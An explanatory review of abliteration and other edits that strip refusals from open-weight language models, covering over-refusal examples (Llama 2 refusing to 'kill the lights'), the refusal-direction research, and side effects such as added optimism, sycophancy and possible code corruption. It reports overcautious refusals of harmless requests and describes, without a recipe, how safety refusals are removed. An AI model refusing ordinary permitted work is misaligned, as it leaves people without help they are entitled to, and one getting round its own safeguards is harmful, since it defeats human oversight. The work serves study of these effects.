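# Over-refusal and behaviour drift in language models edited to refuse less

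## What does it mean to edit a model to refuse less?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. What it writes depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer set during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, and these models are called open-weight models. The term is narrower than "open source" because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, developers of open-weight models generally do not release the training code or data. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own computer and change it.

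A refusal-removal edit is a direct change to a model's weights or internal signals that is meant to make the model refuse fewer requests. Thousands of publicly listed models have had their weights edited for this purpose. Practitioners call the edit abliteration when it targets refusal in general. Most of what researchers know about side effects comes from comparing the model before the edit (the original model) with the model after it (the edited model).

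### How models learn to refuse

After its first training, a model only continues text. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on chosen examples of good answers, and many then use reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards the better of the model's own answers. The model learns to refuse during these later stages. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic version of this training, which uses one set of examples that pairs harmful requests with refusals and another that pairs ordinary requests with helpful answers. A coefficient α between 0 and 1 sets how much the first set counts relative to the second.

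Some of the resulting refusals are justified because the request is harmful. A chatbot should not, for example, tell someone how to build a bomb. The case for such refusals grows stronger as models become able to act in the world as well as write, and even the researchers who showed how easily refusal can be removed insist on this.

Other refusals are of harmless requests, usually ones that look harmful. This is called over-refusal, or false refusal. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) asked Meta's Llama 2 how to "kill the lights" in a room, and the model replied that it could not give instructions for violent activities. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) has a similar example, in which a user wants to stop a process on a Linux computer and the assistant declines to harm Linux processes "or any other living being".

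Xue and colleagues traced this habit to the training examples. Most words in a harmful request are harmless, but training teaches the model to associate all of them with refusal. To test this, they took harmful requests from a training set and had another model remove the harm and keep the rest. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally and securely. Before safety training, their test model refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. With ordinary helpful examples mixed in (α = 0.2), it still refused 71%. That rate fell to 45% when the researchers reworded the requests to resemble the harmful originals less closely. They counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which is a crude method, but the differences are too large to depend on it.

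Human judgement also contributed to over-refusal. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes early models that recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up, traces this evasiveness to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts. The textbook also attributes the problem more to the data and the guidelines behind it than to the training method.

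Another weakness of treating refusal as a yes-or-no decision about the request is that the decision can depend on phrasing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) showed that OpenAI's model o3 fully answered a neutrally phrased technical question about setting off a firework compound, then refused a slightly more suspicious phrasing that asked for the same information. OpenAI's newer method, used for GPT-5, scores the answer instead. The reward is r = h × s, where h is helpfulness and s is safety, each between 0 and 1. An unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a safe but useless one gets little. A model trained this way often gives a partial answer where an older one would have refused, so "refusing less" is harder to define for it.

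### Three ways to get fewer refusals

A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests and watch for misuse, but it loses that control once it publishes the weights. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), users can easily switch off any filter shipped with the weights, modified copies spread irreversibly, and nobody can monitor those copies centrally. People who want fewer refusals differ in their aims and methods.

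The most modest aim is to remove false refusals and keep justified ones. Wang and colleagues tried to do this by editing several chat models. The original 7-billion-weight Llama 2 complied with 14.8% of a difficult set of harmless but alarming-sounding requests, and the edited version complied with 65.6%. Compliance with harmful requests rose only from 2.3% to 3.1%. To get this result, the researchers first separated the model's internal signal for false refusals from its signal for justified ones. When they skipped that step, compliance with harmful requests rose to 46.1%. The two kinds of refusal evidently share much of their internal mechanism, so an edit aimed at one tends to affect the other.

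Abliteration does not try to separate justified refusals from unjustified ones, though people may still have good reasons to use it. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) deals with models that must routinely handle descriptions of crimes. An automatic check flagged 12.3% of the original model's case summaries as sanitised, compared with 3.7% after abliteration. Over-refusal fell to zero on XSTest, a collection of safe prompts that sound unsafe. But justified refusals also became less common, and the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer rose from 14.5% to 55.5%.

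The older method is retraining, in which the editor fine-tunes the model further on examples of compliance. This can change weights throughout the model, rather than altering a particular internal signal. The model may also pick up the examples' style and content along with the willingness to answer. Published models made by either method can be labelled "uncensored", so users can learn little from the label about how the weights were changed.

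### One direction in thirteen models

Direct edits became common after researchers located refusal in models' internal computations. While a model processes a prompt, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A direction is a pattern across those numbers that can vary in strength. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) compared activations on harmful and harmless instructions in 13 chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. In each model, it found one direction whose strength largely determined whether the model refused. The models mostly stopped refusing harmful instructions when the direction was erased, and they refused harmless ones when it was added. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Google's Gemma 7B declined because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

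At the time, the edit appeared to change little besides refusal. Most of the edited models scored close to the originals on tests of knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics, but they consistently did worse on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Preliminary experiments also suggested that the edit did not otherwise change a model's personality. Arditi and colleagues presented the work as proof that such a direction exists, but they considered each of their measures of coherence flawed and acknowledged that they did not know what the direction means. It might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. If so, removing it could affect how a model treats risk in conversations where nobody would expect a refusal.

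Researchers have since disputed whether a single direction fully explains refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found several independent directions that control refusal, and whole regions in which every direction does. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that different kinds of refusal, such as declining to help with a crime and declining a task beyond the model's abilities, correspond to distinct directions. Yet strengthening any of these directions had nearly the same effect, raising justified and false refusals together. Other work, summarised in *Minionese* (2026), separates the internal signal that a request is harmful from the signal that triggers a refusal, so a model may still represent a request as harmful after it has stopped refusing. Young (2026),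 in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, calls the evidence on the single direction mixed. The evidence still supports the practical claim that removing one direction is enough to suppress most safety refusals in many chat models, but this does not show that the direction contains all of refusal or only refusal.

### What should stay the same

Benign behaviour here means how a model handles requests that the edit was not meant to affect, such as those for recipes, letters or spreadsheet formulas. Wollschläger and colleagues include preserving it in their definition of a refusal direction: removing the direction should make the model answer harmful prompts it used to refuse, without changing its normal behaviour on harmless inputs. Benign-behaviour drift is any departure from that standard. A false refusal that disappears after the edit does not count as drift, because the editor wanted it gone.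 A false refusal that remains is a failure of the edit, and a new one is drift in the strict sense.

Discussions of edited models describe four symptoms, illustrated here with invented examples. A gardener asks how to kill the moss on a patio, and a model advertised as never refusing replies that it cannot help with killing. A woman asks whether to put her savings into a friend's café. The original model's reply starts with the rent and the chance of losing everything, while the edited model's reply calls the café a promising opportunity. The treasurer of a chess club asks for a short program to add up membership fees and gets one that looks right but doesn't run because of a stray bracket. A child asks how long a goldfish can remember things, and the edited model answers "three seconds", a myth that the original model had corrected.

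Unedited models also write broken code and repeat myths, so a single bad answer from an edited model does not show that the edit caused it. The useful evidence is a difference between the original and edited models' answers to the same large set of prompts.

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared the optimism of two original models with that of their abliterated counterparts. Each model received the same briefings on 60 companies listed in Warsaw and predicted, every week for 18 weeks, whether the share price would rise or fall. The originals made all 10,800 of their predictions without refusing, so the edit had no refusals to remove. The edited models still predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in one pair and 7.4 in the other. The study is a draft by one independent researcher and covers only two model families, both edited by the same publisher. Even so,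 its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that abliteration changes only refusals.

### How common edited models are, and who is affected

In May 2026, NPR reported that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. The report, carried by WXXI News as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, also cites a US counterterrorism consortium's finding that the site had more abliterated models than models with safeguards removed by other methods. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives a figure of more than 6,500 for July 2026, but that figure also includes models tagged "uncensored", so comparing the two does not show growth between May and July. Both figures count listings, and nobody knows how many people run these models or for what, because the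 models work offline on private computers.

Ordinary users have the most obvious reason to care about side effects. Somebody who downloads an edited model to write crime fiction or test a network's security will probably use it for other things too, and may assume that it is the original model with the refusals removed. Fafuła warns that people who let such a model make decisions for them are deploying "a measurably different decision-maker".

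Researchers also use edited models as test subjects. Xue and colleagues started some of their experiments from "uncensored" models to watch refusal training take effect on models that seldom refused. *Willing but Unable* (2026) used abliteration to test whether code-writing models that refuse to produce insecure code could produce it. The largest original model refused every request, while its edited version wrote syntactically valid code in at least 95% of cases. The gap reflects willingness rather than skill, but the method works only if the edit leaves the model's skill intact. Otherwise, a researcher would mistake damage from the edit for a limit of the original model.

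The effects of a faulty file can also be mistaken for effects of abliteration. Fafuła found that one edited model came with an outdated template, the file that arranges a conversation into the form the model expects, and that it garbled the instructions before the model received them. He discarded the whole run and repeated it with the correct template.

Auditors, who assess whether a model's safeguards hold up, need to know how much refusal an edit removes and whether the edited model remains capable, because a model that answers every request poses a different risk if its answers are bad. Young compared older and newer releases in five pairs of models and found that the answer to whether newer models resist editing better could reverse depending on the pair, the method or the source of the test prompts. He also found that a small shift in the model's predictions for the first token of its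 answer did not guarantee a small loss of capability, although editing programs commonly treat such a shift as a sign of little damage.

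## Does its default personality change?

A model's default personality is the tone, confidence, agreeableness and outlook it shows when no prompt asks for a particular character. Most standard tests cannot detect a change in it because they mark answers right or wrong, so a model could become more cheerful or more sure of itself and still get the same score in mathematics. Arditi and colleagues' preliminary experiments suggested that removing the refusal direction does not change personality. The most detailed evidence against this comes from Fafuła's share-price experiment, which recorded how models decide when they have little reason to prefer either answer.

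### Betting on a coin flip

Fafuła runs a simulated investment fund on the Warsaw Stock Exchange. Language models write briefs on a company's news, finances and share-price chart, and on the wider economy, while other models argue for and against the shares. A model acting as research director reads all this and bets on a rise or a fall. It must state its confidence as a number from 0 to 1, choose a time horizon of one, two or four weeks, list risks, name an event that would reverse the decision, and write a one-sentence "confession" that argues against its own choice.

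For the experiment, he kept everything fixed except the director's decision. He tested four models in that role: Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion weights, Alibaba's Qwen3 with 30 billion, and an abliterated version of each from the publisher huihui-ai. All four received the same briefs and instructions and ran on the same software with the same settings. Each model judged 60 companies in each of 18 weeks between March and July 2026. It answered every question five times, because models choose their words partly at random. This produced 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 in all.

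In a short check, the original models refused nearly all the sensitive prompts and the edited models refused at most 17%, which confirmed that the labels were right. No model refused the share-price task, even on a first attempt, so any difference on that task between an original model and its edited version is a side effect of the editing.

Weekly share price movements are close to coin flips, which makes them useful for testing whether a model leans towards predicting rises or falls, though not for testing forecasting skill. If the answers were knowable, one model might predict more rises because it read the evidence better. But when no model can do much better than chance, a consistent difference between two models that read the same briefs can hardly come from skill, and must come from a leaning towards one answer that isn't based on the evidence.

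The trading results fit this reasoning. None of the four models beat an investor who bought the shares and kept them. Edited Gemma's bets on large companies did better than original Gemma's in weeks when the market rose (an average return of 0.57% against −0.04%) and worse in weeks when it fell (−0.61% against 0.05%). A model that bets on rises more often, without being able to predict which shares will rise, would produce the same pattern.

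### More optimism and fewer words of doubt

The table gives the change from each original model to its edited version, with 95% intervals in brackets. Fafuła calculated the intervals by redrawing the 18 weeks at random 5,000 times and measuring the difference again in each draw. Treating the week as the unit is cautious because companies share the same market news, so a model's 300 answers about one week are not independent.

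| Measure | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bets on a rise | +12.2 points (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 points (5.0 to 9.7) |
| Length of the confession | +4.0 words (3.8 to 4.2) | +7.4 words (7.1 to 7.7) |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of confession | −0.95 (−1.11 to −0.80) | −2.17 (−2.25 to −2.09) |
| Concessive words, such as "although", per 100 words | +1.39 (1.31 to 1.48) | +1.00 (0.88 to 1.12) |
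| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) |
| Share of decisions with a one-week horizon | −0.24 points (−0.54 to −0.02) | −42.0 points (−46.5 to −37.5) |

The edited Gemma bet on a rise about once more in every eight decisions than the original, and the edited Qwen about once more in every fourteen. Both were more optimistic about large companies (by 14.3 points for Gemma and 5.7 for Qwen) and medium-sized ones (11.1 and 8.2). Each edited model was more optimistic than its original in 16 of the 18 weeks.

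Both edited models also wrote longer confessions, with fewer words such as "risk" and "uncertain" and more concessions that admit a problem before dismissing it. Qwen's stated confidence rose by about 11 points on a 100-point scale, while Gemma's fell by less than one point.

The change in time horizon is harder to describe as a change in mood. Original Qwen chose the one-week horizon about 95% of the time, and edited Qwen chose it about 55% of the time. Both versions of Gemma chose it almost always, which left little room to detect a change.

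The edit did not make the decisions less stable. In every model, all five answers agreed on between 91% and 95% of questions. Edited Gemma stated slightly lower confidence, but its answers did not vary more often. A user who relied on its stated confidence to judge how stable its answers were would have been misled.

### Which results were predicted in advance

Fafuła registered three predictions before collecting the data, which guards against picking out striking results afterwards. Only the prediction that edited models would bet on rises more often was confirmed as registered.

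He had also predicted that edited models would give fewer answers with a confidence of 0.45 or below. The models went that low in at most 0.2% of decisions, so there was almost nothing to measure. After seeing the data, he tried a limit of 0.60 instead. With that limit, Gemma's share of low-confidence answers rose from 16% to 30% after editing, the opposite of what he had expected.

The remaining prediction was that edited models would use fewer words of doubt. He had promised to settle the list of words before the run but did so only afterwards, so he classes the result as exploratory. The result also depends on which words are on the list. If it includes concessions as well as uncertainty words, edited Gemma uses slightly more words of doubt than the original (up 0.43 words per 100) and edited Qwen still uses fewer (down 1.17).

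The results on length, average confidence and time horizon are exploratory too, because he had registered no prediction about their direction. Their intervals are narrow, so chance variation between weeks is an unlikely explanation. But a researcher who examines many measures will find some that differ, and nobody has yet repeated these results on new data. The optimism result has a partial repeat inside the study. He planned to run the 40 medium-sized companies only if the 20 large ones showed an effect, and the effect appeared in both groups. The repeat is only partial because both groups cover the same weeks and the same models.

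### Could there be a simpler explanation?

The rising market does not seem to explain the gap between the original and edited models, although the index of large Warsaw companies gained 15.4% over the period. Both versions were tested on the same market, and the gap also appeared in weeks when prices fell. In those weeks it was 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen, which for Qwen was larger than in weeks when prices rose.

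Fafuła rejects another explanation, that an uncensored model simply speaks more freely, for two reasons. The original models never refused the task, so they had no withheld opinions for the edit to release. And if the edit removed inhibitions, both models should have become more confident, but Gemma became less confident.

Neither reason is conclusive. Training a model to refuse may also teach it a milder caution, which appears as hedging in the answers it does give. Arditi and colleagues allowed that the refusal direction might represent danger rather than refusal, and a model that represents danger less strongly could well bet on more rises and mention fewer risks, even if it had never refused anything. The argument from confidence depends on a drop of only 0.008 in Gemma's average, although the increase in its low-confidence answers gives some support. In both models, optimism rose and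 words of doubt became less common, as would be expected from a loss of caution. Such a loss would still be a side effect, but it is unclear whether the edit weakened one general trait or disturbed several unrelated ones.

Fafuła found little of the noise or failure to follow instructions that he would expect if the edit had made the models worse at everything. Every answer from every model followed the required data format. Qwen's two versions performed identically or almost identically on all his checks of instruction-following, even though its confidence and time horizons changed a great deal. Gemma did slightly worse after the edit, with the share of its answers that named a concrete price or level as the reason to reverse a decision falling from 95% to 85%.

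This rules out a general collapse, but damage can also be narrow and consistent. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) examined an abliterated version of Qwen-2.5, an older model from the same family. When asked whether a described situation was wrong, the model almost always answered "no", yet it could still identify harmful situations in a multiple-choice test. The yes-or-no answers alone might suggest that it had become morally indifferent, but much of the change was in how it responded to one form of question. Fafuła's results could be misleading in a similar way, because every decision used the same prompt and the same two labels, "bull" and "bear". A general leaning towards the word "bull" would look like optimism. Rewording the question so that the hopeful answer was sometimes "no" would help to distinguish optimism from a preference for a particular word.

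### How far the result reaches

Fafuła attributes the opposite changes in confidence to differences between Gemma and Qwen, reasoning that the same editor used the same method on both. But the procedure huihui-ai used to edit the models is not fully public, and if the editor adjusted it for each model, that could account for part of the difference.

He also used a single task, in Polish, with one set of sampling settings. The models were playing a research director, so strictly speaking the experiment measured their behaviour in an assigned role rather than their default personality. The comparison is still fair because the original models played the same role, but a model that bets more boldly in that role won't necessarily be bolder when someone asks it about a rash or a job offer. Fafuła accepts this, and adds that the optimism could be one sign of a broader shift towards positive or agreeable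 answers. Finding out whether it is would take tests outside finance.

The mechanism is not yet known either. He suggests measuring how far each model's refusal direction overlaps with a direction for optimism or caution, to see whether the overlap predicts which way the model changes. He has published all 21,600 outputs and his analysis programs but not the briefs, which belong to the simulator, so others can check his calculations but cannot rerun the decisions.

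### What personality questionnaires add

A more direct approach is to ask the models about themselves. In *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) gave questionnaires designed for people to original and altered versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used the Big Five Inventory, which scores openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and the Short Dark Triad, which scores Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. They also used versions of the questions adapted for language models.

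Abliteration shifted the average scores moderately, and the pattern depended on the model. Edited Llama, for example, stayed fairly close to the original on the Big Five questions. In both families, fine-tuning on harmful answers moved the scores much further than abliteration did. Kabir and Tiganj base these conclusions on raw averages, so it is hard to tell whether a moderate shift exceeds the ordinary variation between runs. That variation can be considerable. The founding paper of PERSIST, the project that supplied their questionnaires, reported persistent instability in models' personality scores. Kabir and Tiganj also caution that the scores describe how a model answers standard prompts, and make no literal claim about personality.

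*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that models' descriptions of themselves matched their behaviour poorly, even when the questions were written for language models rather than humans. Each of the 25 models responded 30 times to each of 300 statements about habits that matter in a chatbot, including flattery, over-refusal and hedging. People and other language models also rated the models' actual behaviour, and their ratings agreed moderately, with an average correlation of 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The average correlation between the human ratings and the models' self-descriptions was only 0.09.

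*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) similarly found that questionnaire scores often failed to predict which models would show more of a trait in practice. It tested 25 models on four traits by turning questionnaire statements into realistic situations. For example, a model that agreed with a statement about considering other people's views then had to advise someone in a case where those views mattered.

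*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) faults the test rather than the models. It points out that the Big Five has only a limited ability to predict behaviour, and asks whether narrower questions, put in the same conversation as the task, would predict it better. This is a fair objection to dismissing all self-reports, but it does not make Big Five scores a reliable measure of how an edited model will treat its users.

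Dark Triad scores are also hard to interpret for edited models because many of the statements are unpleasant. A model trained to refuse may reject them or answer with a disclaimer for the same reason that it declines other unpleasant requests. If the edited model agrees with more of them, the score doesn't show whether it has become more manipulative or only more willing to endorse unpleasant statements.

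*Don't Ask* (2026) compared models' numerical ratings of their emotional states with measurements of their activations. The ratings carried some information, but mostly about the state after the question, because asking changed the state. The finding does not directly apply to confidence in a share-price bet, which is a different quantity, but it is another reason to trust what Fafuła's models chose more than the confidence they reported.

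### Flattery, friendliness and tone

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of whether it grows when refusal is suppressed. They changed the internal signals of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B while the models were running, and left the weights unchanged. This resembles abliteration closely enough to be informative, but it does not test the edited files that people download.

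They measured four social behaviours: sycophancy, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits, and trying to keep the user talking. Each had a set of about 110 prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each answer showed the behaviour. To summarise the side effects, they used the root mean square of the changes:

E = √[ (1/n) Σ (y′ − y)² ]

Here y is the original score on a test, y′ is the score after the change, and n is the number of tests. Squaring stops improvements from cancelling out deteriorations, and it gives large changes more weight. Suppressing refusal gave an E of 12.9 points for the social behaviours and 0.9 for reasoning. E hides the direction of a change, but E² can be divided into a harmful part and a beneficial part. The harmful part made up 99%. Sycophancy and efforts to keep the user talking worsened most consistently. The social behaviours were also the most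 affected in smaller Qwen models.

The average includes some techniques that hardly reduced refusals, so it may understate the effect of those that worked. The study has other limitations. The models could write only 64 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph. In earlier work, GPT-4o's agreement with human judges on these behaviours averaged 0.71 on a scale that corrects for chance, lower than for more clear-cut judgements. Siu and colleagues treat the social results as trends rather than precise measurements.

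Some of the personality change may also be lost refusal. Suppose a lonely user asks a chatbot to be their best friend. The original model might politely decline by saying that it is only a program. If the altered model accepts, the judge will record an attempt to create a false friendship. That is a real change for the user, but it is less surprising than a change in a task like Fafuła's, where the model had nothing to decline.

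Moral judgement also changed, but the size of the change varied by model and study. Siu and colleagues found that suppressing refusal sharply lowered Llama's score on short questions of everyday morality but hardly affected Qwen's. Kabir and Tiganj, who edited the weights, found small losses in both models on a similar test, from 72.3% to 68.1% for Qwen and from 70.8% to 66.9% for Llama. The form of the question may explain some of the disagreement, though not Llama's losses. Siu and colleagues had the models choose between lettered options. On that kind of test, abliterated Qwen-2.5 had still recognised harm, even though it said "no" to nearly every direct question about wrongdoing.

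Evidence on tone is thinner and comes from narrow settings. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) removed parts of the refusal direction from Gemma 2 9B and examined how the model refused requests. In one test, the original model answered every harmful request with a formal "I cannot". The edited model did so 75% of the time, and in another 15% it deflected, for instance by remarking that the request was dangerous without explicitly refusing. The refusal direction therefore seems to influence how a model refuses as well as whether it does, but a model that refuses more gently after editing has not necessarily become gentler in general.

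In the criminal-court study, *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, a blunter tone was an improvement. The abliterated model's summaries kept crucial details of an offence that the original sometimes left out. Its translation quality fell by less than 0.1 on a five-point scale. The edit was meant to remove that kind of softening, but a blunter tone might be less welcome in a letter of condolence.

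No systematic study appears to have compared the warmth, humour or flattery of original and abliterated models over long, ordinary conversations. Claims that edited models are colder or more eager to please in everyday chat therefore rest mainly on users' impressions, which are hard to check because few users ask the original model the same questions.

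## Does its code come out corrupted?

Damage to code should be easier to establish than a change of tone, because a computer either runs a program or rejects it. Token-level corruption means wrong, missing, repeated or stray tokens in output that otherwise looks plausible. Even a little can spoil a program. Suppose the chess club treasurer's program keeps a running sum called "total_fees". It fails if the model writes "total_fes" in a later line, drops a closing bracket, or leaves a stray character from another alphabet between two words. If the model repeats the line that adds each member's fee, the program runs but reports twice the right amount.

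A reader of ordinary prose would pass over slips of this size. In code they matter, and the risk grows with length. If every token has the same small chance ε of being wrong, and errors occur independently, the chance that n tokens contain at least one error is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

If a model gets one token in 1,000 wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 10% in a 100-token function, 39% in a 500-token program and 86% in a 2,000-token program. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but real ones are not, since a model that has written one odd token may write more. Some errors also do no harm. Still, the calculation explains how a model could seem fine in short exchanges and be unreliable when it writes a long program.

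### Scores on programming tests

Young gave his edited models two standard tests of Python programming, HumanEval (164 tasks) and MBPP (500 tasks). Each model writes one short program per task, and its score is the share of programs that pass all their task's checks.

Most coding scores changed little. Of the 42 edited models in Young's main comparison, 40 stayed within 8 points of their originals on both coding tests. The two largest losses, both on MBPP, were 13.2 points for an edited version of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 32B and 8.4 points for an edited Gemma 4 31B. Young treats differences of one or two points as noise. He also tested eight abliterated models that other people had published. Four refused less than his best version of the same model, yet their average scores on five tests, including both coding tests, stayed within a point of the originals.

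A control experiment produced much larger losses. Some models rescale each layer's output in a way that lets part of the refusal direction survive an ordinary edit. Young adjusted the edit to account for this in four models, and two of them became much worse at programming. OLMo 2 lost 13.4 points on HumanEval and 19.2 on MBPP, while Gemma 4 lost 53.0 and 33.6.

Gemma's other scores fell much less. It lost 9.7 points on a knowledge test, 10.4 on a test of following instructions and, judging from Young's five-test average, less than one point on school mathematics. The marking may explain some of this difference. The mathematics test checks only the final number, so a misspelt word in the working doesn't affect the score, whereas a misspelt name can make a program fail. But a program also fails if its method is wrong, and the scores don't show which kind of failure became more common.

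### What a pass rate can miss

A pass rate counts failures without recording their causes, so a program with a missing bracket and one with a flawed method both score zero. If editing the model breaks some programs and fixes others, the pass rate may not change. Tests can also miss corruption in comments, error messages or code they never run.

Short tasks make rare errors hard to detect. If an edited model got one token in 5,000 wrong, about 2% of 100-token programs would be spoiled, a difference too small to distinguish from noise in Young's tests. The same error rate would spoil about 33% of 2,000-token programs, which any programmer would notice.

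Young's tests could miss some corruption because they used greedy decoding, in which a model always writes the most likely token. Chat programs often choose tokens at random instead, in proportion to the model's probabilities. Suppose an edit raises the chance of a wrong bracket at some point from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The right bracket is still the most likely token, so a greedy test produces the same program and the same score as before. With random choice, the wrong bracket would appear 100 times as often. Young therefore limits his conclusions to greedy decoding.

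Fafuła's share-price experiment gives some evidence on random choice, though it produced data rather than programs. Every answer was in JSON, which is as strict about brackets and quotation marks as a programming language, and the models never needed a second attempt to get it right. The two edited models could therefore keep to a strict syntax, at least in short answers with a prescribed layout. Misspelt words inside the quotation marks would have gone unnoticed, because JSON allows any text there.

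Finding corruption takes several checks, because each catches different faults:

- Parsing, in which software works out a program's structure, finds a lost bracket and most stray characters. It doesn't find a misspelt name, which is grammatically as good as any other name.
- Compiling, which translates a program into a form the computer can run, also finds undefined names in languages such as Java. Python usually reports a misspelt name only when it reaches the line in question.
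- Running tests finds a misspelt name in Python if a test reaches that line. It also finds the repeated line in the treasurer's program, provided the test includes the right total.
- Comparing tokens with the original model's output can find what the other checks miss, such as a stray character in a comment.

The last check needs care, because two sound programs can differ in many harmless ways. If one model writes "sum" where the other writes "total", much of what follows will differ too. A better method is to feed the original model's program to the edited model token by token and look for tokens to which the edited model gives an unusually low probability. Checking tokens individually matters because an average can hide a large drop. If one token's log-probability falls by 5, its probability drops to less than a hundredth of what it was, but the average log-probability over a 500-token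 program falls by only 0.01.

Simple searches for garbled text are of limited use. Young's software flagged answers that were empty, highly repetitive or largely unprintable, which made up at most 0.6% (about 8 in 1,322) of the answers from any original or main edited model. This is good evidence against a general collapse, but the answers came from his refusal tests rather than his coding tests, and the software could not detect an isolated bad token. It flagged repetition only when more than half of an answer's four-word sequences were repeats or when very few of its words were distinct.

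The search also wrongly flagged some sound code. One rule flagged 162 answers for long runs of the same character. A stricter version did not flag 119 of them, which mostly contained hexadecimal constants, a long string copied from the prompt, or decorative lines in coherent code.

Length limits can also produce broken programs. In the same refusal tests, 65.8% of the main edited models' non-refusing answers hit a 512-token limit. A program cut off in the middle will often fail to parse, even if every token before the cut is correct, so a fair check has to count unfinished programs separately.

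### Finding and repairing security flaws

*Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test of coding ability, comparing original and edited versions of Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B on defensive security work. The edit made little difference on one task, judging whether a piece of code contained a vulnerability. Gemma's score went from 58.4% to 57.2%, and Qwen's from 55.7% to 56.8%. The edited versions were slightly better at pointing to the vulnerable line, though all four models were poor at this. The share of first guesses that were right rose from 9.0% to 10.1% for Gemma and from 4.1% to 7.0% for Qwen.

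One result is weak evidence of damage. On the yes-or-no task, 8.3% of edited Qwen's answers were unusable, compared with 3.4% of the original's. Unusable answers include both refusals and malformed output, and the totals do not separate the two. Since the edit should have made refusals rarer, malformed output may have become more common.

Li and colleagues also had both versions of Gemma write patches, small changes that repair a program. Software then tried to apply each patch, compile the result and run tests. For 59 Java vulnerabilities, each presented in three wordings, the edited model's patch compiled in 32.8% of cases and the original's in 9.0%.

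Most of this gap comes from whether the models supplied a patch at all. The original model gave 32 usable patches when the request used neutral language, but only 13 when it mentioned an authorised security review and 8 when it used security jargon. The edited model gave 40 usable patches with neutral language and 80 in total with the other two wordings. Both models rarely produced complete repairs, with six from the edited model and two from the original.

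Neutral requests give a fairer comparison of coding skill because the original model is less likely to refuse them. The table shows how many patches passed each stage with neutral wording. Li and colleagues report no compiling stage for Python.

| Language and cases | Version of Gemma | Usable | Applied | Compiled | Passed final tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java, 59 | Original | 32 | 29 | 11 | 2 |
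| Java, 59 | Edited | 40 | 38 | 19 | 1 |
| Python, 71 | Original | 68 | 61 | – | 6 |
| Python, 71 | Edited | 61 | 58 | – | 5 |
| C and C++, 65 | Original | 62 | 58 | 36 | 7 |
| C and C++, 65 | Edited | 54 | 50 | 29 | 4 |

The most useful measure of corruption is the share of applied patches that compiled, since it excludes cases where the model supplied no patch. Across Java, C and C++, 47 of the original model's 87 applied patches compiled, as did 48 of the edited model's 88, so the edited model's code was no more likely to be broken by this measure. The evidence is modest, because the two models succeeded in patching different programs and a patch can fail to compile for reasons other than a stray token.

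The edited model did worse at the first stage in Python, C and C++, failing to give a usable patch in 21 of 136 cases, compared with 6 for the original. Refusals probably do not explain the difference, because the prompts were worded neutrally and the edit was meant to reduce refusals. The edited model may have followed the required format less reliably, but the counts do not show what was wrong with the unusable answers.

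### Reports from users

People who find a stray bracket in an edited model's code can report it on the model's download page or in the editing software's issue tracker. These reports can reveal a real fault before any researcher studies it, but they are evidence about the edit only if they include the original model's answers to the same prompts.

Neither Young's study nor Li and colleagues' confirms the reports of corrupted code. Both measured whether programs worked and did not set out to count misspelt names, lost brackets or stray characters. Their results make severe and widespread corruption unlikely in most of the models tested, but they do not give an error rate per token, and even a low rate could be a nuisance in long programs.

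A practitioner's result can be hard to reproduce, as Young found with a report about refusals. According to its download page, an edited Qwen3.8 27B refused none of 100 test prompts. Young ran the same kind of edit twice with the same default settings, and his versions refused 59 and 63 of 100. So a useful report of corrupted code would identify the exact files and settings and include several answers from both models.

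### Faults in the packaging

Some apparent damage can come from the files published with the model's weights rather than from the edit. These files include the conversation template and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. If the marker for the end of an answer is wrong, for example, a sound model may run on and repeat itself.

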